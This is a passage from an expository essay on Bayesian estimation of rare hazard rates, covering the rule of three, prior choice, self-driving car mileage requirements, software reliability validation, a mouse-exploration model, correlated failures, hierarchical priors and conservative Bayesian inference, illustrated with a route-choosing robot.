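| The robot's, Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 1099) | 0.0009 | 0.0027 |

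The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant for analysts with little information, yet after 1,000 safe exposures the uniform prior gives a posterior mean about twice as high. More safe exposures will not reduce this ratio, because without failures the mean is a/(a + b + n), and as n grows the ratio of the two means approaches the ratio of their values of a, which here is two. If the 1,000 exposures had included ten failures, the means would have been 0.0110 and 0.0105. A factor of two can change a decision. If the short route saves 1 unit and a failure loses 1,500, the threshold is about 0.0007, so after 1,000 safe crossings the robot takes the long route under the uniform prior and the short route under the Jeffreys prior.

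Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the uniform prior is one of only two common non-informative priors that agree with the rule of three. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, concluded that classical statistics has no acceptable way to handle a count of zero and that Bayesian methods are necessary. But with Bayesian methods, the difficulty is choosing the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when there are few or no failures, the unjustified assumptions in a convenient prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

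Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should build the prior from what they know. They discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, when the old agent caused about 15 per 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, which nobody would have thought likely. Their prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has a mean equal to the old agent's risk of 0.15% and gives a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is less than five times that. The posterior mean is 0.022%.

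This prior is more sensible than a uniform one, but the result is still odd. The estimate has dropped to about a seventh of the old agent's risk, although the old agent would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The drop comes from the very small value of a, which represents a belief that the risk is probably close to zero and occasionally much higher. The analysts may not have meant to assume that.

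Using the upper bound on a rate is cautious only if a higher rate calls for more caution. The same paper describes a case where a higher rate calls for less. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected roughly one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three bound, the probability that she had the disorder is just under 2%. If the rate is 1 in 14,000, the posterior mean from the experts' prior, the probability is about 5%. The upper bound makes the disorder look less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

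### Telling two rates apart

Often the agent only has to choose between two possibilities. Suppose a route's hazard rate is either 0.001 or 0.01, and the two are equally likely at the start. A safe exposure has probability 0.999 under the lower rate and 0.99 under the higher, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach odds of 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, the agent needs n safe exposures such that

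(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20/ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

In general, for a lower rate p₁ and a higher rate p₂,

n = ln(target odds/starting odds)/ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]

When both rates are small, the denominator is close to p₂ − p₁, so rates ten times lower take ten times as many exposures to tell apart.

| Lower rate | Higher rate | Safe exposures needed for 20 to 1 from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 31 |
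| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 331 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | about 3,327 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | about 33,284 |

The starting odds matter less than the rates, because they affect the number of safe exposures needed only through their logarithm. An agent that begins with odds of 9 to 1 against the lower rate needs about 574 safe exposures instead of 331.

These figures assume no failures. Even at a rate of 0.001, there is a 28% chance of at least one failure in 331 exposures, and each failure sets the agent back. With failures included, an agent on the safer route takes about 445 exposures on average to reach 20 to 1.

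Rates that are close together take far longer to tell apart. To distinguish 0.019 from 0.021 at the same odds, the robot would need about 30,000 crossings on average. But it has little reason to try, because at either rate taking the wrong route loses it only 0.05 units a crossing. The hardest rates to tell apart are also those where a mistake does the least harm, which is a point in the tracker's favour.

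### One failure against one safe exposure

A failure carries much more information than a safe exposure. After 100 safe exposures, a tracker with a uniform prior has a Beta(1, 101) posterior with a mean of 1/102, or 0.0098. One more safe exposure lowers the mean to 1/103, or 0.0097. A failure raises it to 2/103, or 0.0194, nearly double. The tracker then needs 101 more safe exposures to return to its earlier estimate. Under the Jeffreys prior, the failure would nearly triple the mean, from 0.0050 to 0.0147.

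A failure also shifts the odds far more than a safe exposure does when the candidate hazard rates are 0.001 and 0.01. One failure is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so it divides the odds for the lower rate by ten, and it takes about 254 safe exposures to restore them.

The update is balanced, although an observer could mistake it for panic. Before the next exposure, the tracker with the uniform prior gives a probability of 1/102 to its hazard estimate rising by 0.0096 and 101/102 to it falling by 0.000095. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

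The typical record can still mislead. Imagine 1,000 robots that each face a hazard rate of 0.001 and start from a Beta(1, 999) prior, whose mean equals that rate. After 500 crossings, about 606 robots have had no failure and estimate 0.00067. The others have had at least one and estimate 0.0013 or more. The average estimate is correct, but most of the robots underestimate the hazard by a third.

### The 275 million miles

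Kalra and Paddock applied the reasoning behind the rule of three to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has this death rate, each mile passes without a death with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109. To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least this safe, a fleet has to drive n miles without a death, where

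1 − Rⁿ = 0.95

n = ln 0.05/ln R ≈ 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. The same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The figure is fairly robust to the statistical method. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found that a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives the same distance to within one mile, although a Jeffreys prior reduces it to about 176 million miles, and methods that use a set of priors can raise or lower it. The blog Driverless Future uses fatal crashes per mile instead of deaths per mile and gets 291 million miles. Crashes are probably the better count, because deaths in the same crash are not independent.

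A fleet is likely to pass this test only if its cars are much safer than the standard. The test is set so that a car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times safer has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

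Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot prove the safety of self-driving cars before their release. This conclusion depends on the size of the fleet, since 1,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. But the calculation holds only if the car and the roads stay the same during that time, and engineers constantly change a car while developing it.

### Why operation alone cannot show very high reliability

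The requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is far stricter than any on the roads, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no feasible amount of failure-free operation can show that a system meets such a target.

Their argument starts with the chance of future survival. At a known failure rate r, a system runs for a further time t without failing with probability e⁻ʳᵗ. Averaging this over the Gamma posterior after t₀ failure-free hours gives

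P(no failure for a further t hours) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

An observer who starts with a flat prior over all rates has a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is then one half. So this observer must watch a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before assigning it an even chance of running for another billion.

A stronger prior helps, but then the prior supplies nearly all the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer must believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of running for a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An observer with this prior already gave the system a 45.8% chance before the test, which raised it only to 50%.

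Littlewood and Strigini consider what evidence could give the observer good reason for such a belief. A good record with earlier products is weak evidence because there are so few earlier products. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a uniform prior still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Independent teams can write several versions of a program as backups for each other, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Together these sources justify more confidence than any one of them, but still orders of magnitude less than the belief requires.

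Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough to make the test practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

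Littlewood and Strigini accept that some products have proved extremely reliable over long use in very many copies, but they claim that nobody could have known this at the start. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on the article, they add that they never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often credit them with one, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but such a test is only as good as the simulator and the program that judges the results. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one proposed for a newer British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹.

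## What a wrong prior or a wrong model does to caution

The first premise of the argument for the tracker is that the prior and the model fit the world. Experience corrects a wrong prior if the model is right, though perhaps slowly and after serious mistakes. But when the model is wrong, more evidence can simply make the robot more certain of a misleading estimate, no matter how long it keeps learning.

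### A bold robot and a fearful one

Suppose the short route is very dangerous, with a true hazard rate of 0.10, and the robot starts from Beta(1, 999). This prior has a mean of 0.001 and gives a probability of less than two in a billion to any rate above the threshold of 0.02. The robot gives up the short route when its posterior mean reaches the threshold:

(1 + k)/(1000 + n) = 0.02

If failures occur at the expected rate, k is 0.1n and the solution is n ≈ 238, so the robot makes about 238 crossings and fails on about 24 of them. It loses 4 units per crossing on average, so the mistake leads to a loss of about 950 units. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the robot would usually have stopped at its second failure, after about 20 crossings and a loss of 80 units.

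Now suppose the route is fairly safe, with a true rate of 0.005, and the robot starts from Beta(1, 19). The prior mean is 0.05, which is above the threshold of 0.02. After n safe crossings the posterior mean is 1/(20 + n), which first drops below the threshold at n = 31. The robot has an 86% chance of making 31 crossings without a failure, so if it kept using the route it would probably learn that the route is safe enough. But a robot that looks only one crossing ahead goes round on the first trip and on every later one, because it learns nothing about the short route by going round.

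The fearful robot forgoes 0.75 units a trip. After about 1,270 trips it has given up as much as the bold robot lost, but its record contains no failures and looks excellent. It is also much less confident in its choice than the bold robot, because its prior gives a 32% probability that the route is worth taking.

### The mean of a prior and its strength

The two priors differ in strength as well as in mean. The strength of a Beta prior is its total number of pseudo-counts, a + b, which is 1,000 for the bold robot and 20 for the fearful one. Let m be the prior mean, s the strength, c the risk threshold and p the true hazard rate. If the robot keeps crossing and fails at the expected pace, its posterior mean after n crossings is (ms + pn)/(s + n). Setting this equal to c gives the number of crossings it needs before it chooses correctly:

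n = s × (c − m)/(p − c)

| Prior | Mean | Strength | True hazard rate | Crossings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | about 24 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.10 | about 238 |
| Beta(10, 9990) | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.10 | about 2,375 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 | about 40 |
| Beta(10, 190) | 0.05 | 200 | 0.005 | about 400 |

The formula is only approximate for weak priors because failures come in whole numbers. It gives 40 crossings for the fearful robot instead of 31 because it allows for an occasional failure, and a single failure would raise the number of safe crossings required by 50.

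The number of crossings needed is proportional to the strength of the prior. The mean matters less for a bold prior, because c − m can never exceed 0.02. With a strength of 1,000, a prior with a mean of 0.0001 needs about 249 crossings, only slightly more than the 238 needed with a mean of 0.001. This limit doesn't apply to a fearful prior. With a strength of 20 and a mean of 0.5, the robot would need about 640 crossings to learn that the route is fairly safe.

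An engineer who is unsure of a prior might keep its mean and reduce its strength. The tracker then updates faster, but it can also start out more confident. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three priors for the probability that a safety system fails on demand, all with a mean of 0.0001.

| Prior | Probability that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Effect of a first failure on the mean |
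|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20000) | 60% | multiplies it by 1.5 |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 63% | doubles it |
| Beta(0.1, 1000) | 83% | multiplies it by 11 |

The weakest of the three priors puts most of its probability very close to zero, as the prior of Winkler and colleagues does for the contrast agent. An assessor who chose it out of modesty would start with more confidence that the system meets its target than either of the other two priors would give.

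### Mice and a harmless object

Priors of different means and strengths might also explain why some animals are timid and others bold. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) recorded how mice approached an unfamiliar object placed near a corner of a familiar arena. The object was harmless and offered no reward. At first every mouse kept its nose towards the object and its tail behind, a posture associated with cautious inspection. Some mice later approached with the tail exposed, and others never did.

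In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) fitted a Bayesian hazard tracker to the behaviour of 26 of these mice. They classified 12 as brave because these mice switched to confident approaches and later spent less time at the object. Five intermediate mice switched but did not later spend less time there. The nine timid mice never switched.

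The model gives a mouse a safe nest and an object that it can visit for two, three or four turns at a time. The mouse imagines that a predator might detect it during the visit. A confident approach yields more information than a cautious one, but leaves less chance of escape after detection. The probability of detection rises with the length of the stay, and Shen and Dayan build it from separate Beta variables θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄, one for each turn after the first:

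hₜ = 1 − (1 − θ₂) × … × (1 − θₜ)

hₜ is the hazard of a stay of t turns. Each extra turn multiplies the chance of going undetected by a factor below one, so the hazard rises with t. The update is as simple as the robot's, since a stay of t turns without detection adds one safe pseudo-count to every θ up to θₜ.

A short stay also lowers the hazard of longer stays, because θ₂ is a factor in all of their hazards. In an example with invented numbers, the flexible prior Beta(1, 4) and the inflexible prior Beta(10, 40) both give each θ a mean of 0.2.

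| | Two turns | Three turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard before any visit, either prior | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| After ten safe two-turn visits, Beta(1, 4) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| After ten safe two-turn visits, Beta(10, 40) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With the flexible prior, ten safe visits of four turns would lower the four-turn hazard much further, to 0.19. A mouse that only makes short visits never gets this evidence.

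The average fitted prior mean for the second turn was similar in all groups, at 0.22 for brave mice, 0.26 for intermediate ones and 0.28 for timid ones. The groups differed more in the hazard they expected from longer stays and in how firmly they expected it. Brave mice had flexible priors with a slowly rising hazard, and the fitted hazard for one of them was close to zero after ten visits. Timid mice had inflexible priors with a steeply rising hazard, and ten short visits barely changed the estimate for the timid mouse that Shen and Dayan show for comparison.

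Because the object never rewards the mice, Shen and Dayan also give each mouse in the model a store of curiosity as a reason to visit. The store shrinks while the mouse is at the object and slowly refills. A timid mouse uses up most of its store before its estimate of the hazard has fallen far enough for a confident approach, so it then returns only occasionally, for short visits. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually approach confidently, because all their evidence points towards safety, but that this could take a very long time. The experiment ended too early to test this prediction.

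Any expectation of a predator was too high for this arena, but the tracker's prior could still be reasonable for the places where mice live. Shen and Dayan mention related evidence that ground squirrels that shared their habitat with a predator kept further away from it in tests than squirrels from elsewhere.

### Fearful beliefs or aversion to risk

Shen and Dayan's model includes a second source of timidity, aversion to risk. Each mouse judges its options by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a given worst fraction of outcomes. A mouse that averages over a smaller fraction gives more weight to being caught, so it can act timidly without thinking that a predator is likely. Shen and Dayan could not separate this risk aversion from a fearful prior when they fitted the model.

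For example, suppose one robot starts from Beta(1, 19) and judges the next crossing by its average outcome. After n safe crossings, its mean failure probability is 1/(20 + n). A second robot starts from Beta(0.5, 19.5), which has a lower mean of 0.025, but judges the crossing by the average of the worst half of outcomes. This doubles the weight of failures as long as they take up less than half of the outcomes. After n safe crossings, the second robot therefore acts on 2 × 0.5/(20 + n), which also equals 1/(20 + n). Both robots refuse the short route at first, and both would accept it after 31 safe crossings.

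A failed first crossing would distinguish the two robots, because the first would then act on a hazard of 0.095 and the second on 0.143. The mice never met a predator, so their behaviour could not provide this kind of evidence. The actual model is more complicated, because it plans several turns ahead and also applies the extra weight to the risk of dying after detection, but its fits showed a similar trade-off. A timid mouse could have either a high expectation of danger with mild risk aversion or a lower expectation with stronger risk aversion.

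Shen and Dayan checked their method by simulating mice with known parameters and fitting the model to the simulated behaviour. They report that the average fitted values were close to the true ones for the store of curiosity and its rate of refilling, but not for risk aversion or most of the hazard prior. A peer reviewer asked them to soften their claim that brave mice were neutral towards risk and timid ones averse to it. The published abstract calls the brave mice only "potentially more risk neutral".

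The model fitted the behaviour equally well when every mouse was neutral towards risk and only the priors varied, but less well when all the mice shared one hazard prior and only their risk aversion varied. For example, some mice stayed for three turns but never four, and the model reproduces this only with a prior that makes the fourth turn especially dangerous. This is evidence that the mice need different priors within the model, but not that they were neutral towards risk.

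It is also weak evidence that mice hold probability distributions at all. Shen and Dayan fitted nine parameters per mouse to four or five summary figures, such as the time of the switch to confident approaches, so a close match is not very surprising. Akiti and colleagues explained the same experiment with a kind of learning that involves no planning ahead. In their account, a mouse starts with a predicted level of threat and some uncertainty about it, both of which vary between individuals, and then adjusts the prediction using prediction errors. Shen and Dayan's model covers more of the behaviour, including the length and frequency of visits, but it also fails on some of it. A few mice shortened their visits late in the experiment, which the model does not allow.

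Nine other mice already knew the object and met it in a new setting. As expected, their fitted hazard priors were lower and firmer than those of the brave mice. Their fitted risk aversion was also lower, although Shen and Dayan think of it as a trait that might be stable over time. Familiarity may have changed only what the mice expected, and the fit may have wrongly attributed part of that change to risk aversion, but the data can't settle this.

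Better experiments could distinguish the effect of a prior from risk aversion, because the effect of a prior fades with learning while risk aversion continues to affect choices. If both robots knew for certain that the hazard rate was 0.015, the ordinary robot would take the short route, and the one that considers only the worst half of outcomes would still go round. Shen and Dayan suggest testing animals in a series of environments for this reason.

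### Failures that come in clusters

More data cannot fix a model that leaves out how failures occur. The Beta-Bernoulli update assumes that crossings are independent, but real failures often cluster. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change, and a program with corrupted internal state may keep failing until someone restarts it.

Salako and Zhao study clustering with a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the overall failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at p, the probability of a failure after a success has to be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The probability of n safe exposures in a row is then

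(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the exposures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is larger than p, failures cluster, as do successes.

Suppose the short route has an overall hazard rate of 0.03, which is too dangerous, and λ is 0.9, so failures come in runs of ten on average, with long safe periods between them. The robot has a 71% chance of completing its first 100 crossings without a failure, compared with 4.8% if crossings were independent. It will probably conclude that the rate is about 0.005. A robot that modeled the clustering would stop after the first failure, but this one treats it as an isolated accident. Starting from Beta(1, 99) and after 100 safe crossings, it needs four failures in a row before its estimate passes the threshold, and there is a 73% chance that the first failure leads straight to three more.

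Clustering also makes a record less informative. With these values, 1,000 crossings determine the overall rate about as precisely as 54 independent ones would. The robot treats all 1,000 as independent, so its posterior is far too narrow.

An assessor may not know whether exposures are independent. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a probability that successive tests are positively correlated, and report the lowest confidence in the system that any prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs would give. In one example, the assessor wants to show that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the lowest confidence is close to the confidence calculated by assuming independence. As tests without a failure accumulate, confidence under independence rises towards certainty,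 but the lowest confidence peaks and then falls towards zero.

Success can lower confidence, though this seems absurd. For example, suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system has independent failures at a rate of 0.001. The assessor gives the other 5% to the possibility that the rate is 0.03 and the tests are so alike that the system will pass all of them or fail all of them.

| Tests without a failure | Probability that the system is the safer one |
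|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 12% |

Even a system with a rate of 0.001 would probably have failed by the 5,000th test, whereas the more dangerous system has a 0.97 probability of passing all the tests, however many there are. A perfect record is now a reason to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the program that checks the results is missing failures.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much a small doubt about the independence of tests can weaken a reliability claim. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain of independence can claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1. Salako and Zhao call the difference four orders of magnitude, though the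 ratio is about 2,100. The higher bound is a worst case rather than an estimate. It depends on the assessor being unable to rule out perfect correlation, and evidence that the tests vary in difficulty could lower it a lot.

Assuming independence does less harm in other cases. If the system is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all, the absence of faults could explain a perfect record, and confidence no longer collapses. An assessor who is 70% sure that there are no faults and gives 5% to positive correlation will eventually have at least about 93% confidence. A few isolated failures can also help, because they show that the tests don't all have to turn out the same way. In an example with self-driving cars, confidence falls towards zero if there are no failures, but with some failures it can eventually approach certainty. This takes many more miles with each additional failure,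 and even more if the failures are consecutive. Doubts about negative correlation barely changed the results for records without a failure.

The Klotz model is itself an approximation. It assumes that the correlation never changes and that each outcome depends only on the one before. Salako and Zhao follow the statistician Draper's suggestion to repeat the analysis with a slightly more general model that contains the original as a special case. If the conclusion still holds, the doubtful assumption probably did little harm.

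### One rate for unequal places

The tracker can also go wrong by combining crossings of different places in one record, even if the robot can tell the places apart. Suppose the robot uses ten bridges equally often, nine with a hazard rate of 0.002 and the tenth with a rate of 0.10. As on the site with two kinds of short route, the robot's estimate approaches the average, here 0.0118. This is below the threshold, so the robot uses all ten bridges and loses an average of 4 units each time it crosses the tenth.

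More data only make the robot more certain of the average. After 10,000 crossings, its 95% interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.014, and no bridge has a rate in this range. Keeping a separate record for each bridge would solve the problem, because failures on the tenth bridge would then affect only the estimate for that bridge. But the robot would have to learn about every new bridge as if it had never seen one before.

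### Sharing evidence between similar places

A hierarchical prior is a compromise between one record and many. It assumes that each bridge has its own hazard rate, and that all the rates come from a shared Beta distribution whose mean m and strength s are also unknown. The robot begins with a prior over m and s and updates it with the records from all the bridges. The shared distribution then serves as the prior for each bridge. For given values of m and s, the estimate for a bridge with k failures in n crossings is

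(ms + k)/(s + n)

This is the same weighted average, except that the robot has learned the prior mean and the strength s from other bridges. If the bridges are alike, s is large and the robot relies mostly on the group. If they vary a lot, s is small and it soon relies mostly on each bridge's own record. Assuming one rate for all bridges is the extreme case in which s is infinite, so the hierarchical prior is a generalisation of the kind that Draper recommends. Reliability engineers also use hierarchical priors, and Salako and Zhao cite two applications, both called two-stage Bayesian methods.

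For the ten bridges, a Beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the true rates has m = 0.0118 and a strength of only about 12.5. If a bridge has two failures in its first 20 crossings, the robot's estimate for it rises to 0.066, and the robot goes around that bridge. If all 20 crossings are safe, the estimate falls to 0.0045. If the ten rates instead had the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.0015, the matching strength would be about 5,200, and two failures in 20 crossings would raise the estimate only from 0.0118 to 0.0121. The robot would treat the failures as bad luck, which is reasonable if the bridges really are that similar.

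Sharing evidence between places misleads the robot when one place differs greatly from the others. Suppose the robot has crossed nine well-built bridges for years and has learned a shared distribution with a mean of 0.002 and a strength of 2,000. It then reaches an old wooden bridge with a hazard rate of 0.10. If it uses the shared distribution as a fixed prior, it will need about 450 crossings and 45 failures to change its mind. This is worse than the bold robot's mistake, even though the prior comes from real experience. A robot that keeps updating s would correct itself sooner, because failures on the wooden bridge are also evidence that bridges vary more than it thought. It would do even better if its model included the building material, so that evidence from steel bridges had less influence on its estimates for wooden ones.

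The robot also needs enough bridges to learn how much they differ. Two or three provide little information about s, so the robot's initial guess about how much bridges vary largely determines how much information it shares between them. A single Beta distribution may also have the wrong shape. For example, it can't represent one group of bridges near 0.002 and another near 0.10, which would require a model with two groups.

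The mice in Shen and Dayan's model also share evidence between short and long stays, so a safe visit of two turns makes a visit of four turns seem less dangerous. This helps a mouse become bolder around a harmless object, but Shen and Dayan point out that a clever predator could exploit it by waiting until the mouse had stopped expecting an attack.

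## Using a set of priors in place of a single one

A hierarchical prior still requires the engineer to choose a complete distribution, one level higher up. An engineer who is unsure about a prior can instead write down the few things the evidence supports, consider every prior that agrees with them, and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of those priors.

### What a complete prior adds

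Suppose engineers have inspected the short route and are 90% sure that its hazard rate is at most 0.002. They have no view on how the other 10% is spread. The Beta-Bernoulli update requires a full distribution, so they pick a Beta prior that fits their statement. Beta(1, 1150) and Beta(0.1, 133) both fit. Beta(1, 1150) gives a probability of less than one in ten billion to a rate above the robot's threshold of 0.02, while Beta(0.1, 133) gives it about one in 430. The engineers expressed no opinion about rates above 0.02, so this difference comes from the choice of prior.

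A hundred safe crossings would not show which prior is better, because such a run has a probability of 92% under Beta(1, 1150) and 95% under Beta(0.1, 133). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* traces this difficulty to the origin of convenient priors, which statisticians adopted for problems with plenty of failures, where the data soon outweigh the prior. Operators of safety-critical systems seldom have such data, so any assumption hidden in the prior still affects the conclusion.

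### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from a few constraints on the prior and reports the least favourable conclusion that any prior meeting them allows. Earlier versions dealt with systems such as nuclear protection software, where testing normally produces no failures at all. In their 2020 study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures. Their assessor states two things about the hazard rate:

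P(rate ≤ g) = θ

P(rate ≥ f) = 1

Here g is the engineering goal, θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and f is a lower bound on the rate for any car, because a tyre can burst however good the software is. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most c, a less strict limit than g.

Infinitely many priors satisfy the two constraints. To find the worst one for a record of n safe exposures, consider where a sceptic would put the probability. The share θ has to lie between f and g, and the sceptic puts all of it at g, where a safe record is least likely and so earns the car the least credit. The remaining 1 − θ could lie between g and c, but there it would support the claim. The sceptic therefore puts it just above c, where the claim is false but a safe record is still as likely as possible. The worst prior has only these two points, and the confidence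 it leaves in the claim is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − c)ⁿ]

Every other prior that meets the constraints gives at least this much confidence. The assessor only has to tell rate g from rate c, starting from odds of θ to 1 − θ, so the earlier formula for telling two rates apart gives the number of safe exposures needed.

For the short route, g is 0.002, c is 0.02 and the starting odds are 9 to 1. The robot needs 42 safe crossings to reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. With the Beta(1, 1150) prior, it would have needed none.

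### Miles without a death

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. They set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim takes 69 million miles without a death if the prior confidence that the car meets the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation gave 275 million for the same claim. The other rows of the table follow from the same formula.

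| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The conservative method can require a quarter of the classical mileage because it counts the assessor's 90% confidence before the test, which is already a strong assumption. The classical calculation ignores prior knowledge, and an assessor who starts at even odds gets almost exactly the classical figure.

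No amount of mileage supports a claim stricter than the goal, g. The assessor said that the rate is at most g with probability θ, and one prior that fits this statement puts all of that probability at exactly g. That prior gives no probability to any lower rate, and updating can't raise a probability of zero. Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but take many miles. With 90% prior confidence, CBI requires more miles than the classical method for any limit up to about a third above the goal, because a car at the goal is then hard to distinguish from a car just beyond the limit. An assessor who wants to claim more needs evidence for a further constraint on the prior, such as some confidence that the rate is below g.

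### After a death

After one death, the sceptic changes the prior to make good cars look as unlikely as possible to have caused a death. This means moving good cars' share of the probability from the goal down to the floor f, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is close to impossible at that rate, so the one that occurred counts heavily against the car.

Suppose a car reaches 69 million miles and then kills someone. By the same formula with one failure included, it would need about 1.5 billion further miles without a death to bring the assessor back to 95% confidence. Under a uniform prior, 435 million miles in total would have been enough. Zhao and colleagues also considered the claim that a fleet with 43 deaths is 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting this claim requires 6.4 billion miles under a uniform prior and 79 billion under CBI. They defend the difference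 as in the interest of public safety.

The floor deserves more scrutiny than it gets here. It has practically no effect when the record contains no deaths, but it matters a lot after one death. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the car in the example would need about 850 million further miles instead of 1.5 billion. If it were zero, no number of miles would restore the assessor's confidence. Few people could say which of two such tiny rates is the right floor.

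### Cautious for one question, rash for another

The worst prior depends on the question, as Zhao and colleagues show by comparing confidence in a limit with the expected failure rate. For the expected rate, the worst prior again has two points, one of them at the goal, but the other is no longer just above c. A higher rate raises the average more, but a safe record would soon refute a rate that is too high. The worst position is between these extremes and moves down as safe exposures accumulate.

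The short route after ten safe crossings shows how much this can matter. The engineers are still committed only to 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.002.

| | Lowest confidence that the rate is at most 0.02 | Highest expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct worst case | 92% | 0.0057 |
| Using the worst prior for the other question | 96% | 0.0035 |

A robot that must be 95% confident before it crosses would set out 32 crossings too early if it used the prior that is worst for the expected rate. And if a failure lost 200 units, making the threshold for the mean 0.005, a robot that used the prior that is worst for confidence would cross while the worst-case mean was still above the threshold. Such mistakes can only make the robot too optimistic, because no prior in the set is more pessimistic about a question than the one that is worst for it. An engineer therefore can't make a tracker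 conservative for every question by choosing a single pessimistic prior.

### Two estimators for a robot

The underwater vehicle in Zhao and colleagues' paper cleans mooring chains and needs estimates of several rates while it works. It uses one estimator for events that happen at most once, such as wrecking itself, and another for events that recur, such as a failed cleaning. Both estimators produce a range of posterior means instead of a single number.

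The estimator for one-off events uses partial priors, in which the engineer divides the possible rates into bands and gives each band a probability. Safety standards already use such bands. IEC 61508, for example, assigns safety functions to levels according to whether they fail on between 1 and 10% of demands, between 0.1 and 1%, and so on. The estimator then finds the lowest and highest posterior mean that any prior with those band probabilities could give after a time t without the event. Because it gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, it also works for desirable events, such as completing a difficult task, where the lower limit is the cautious one.

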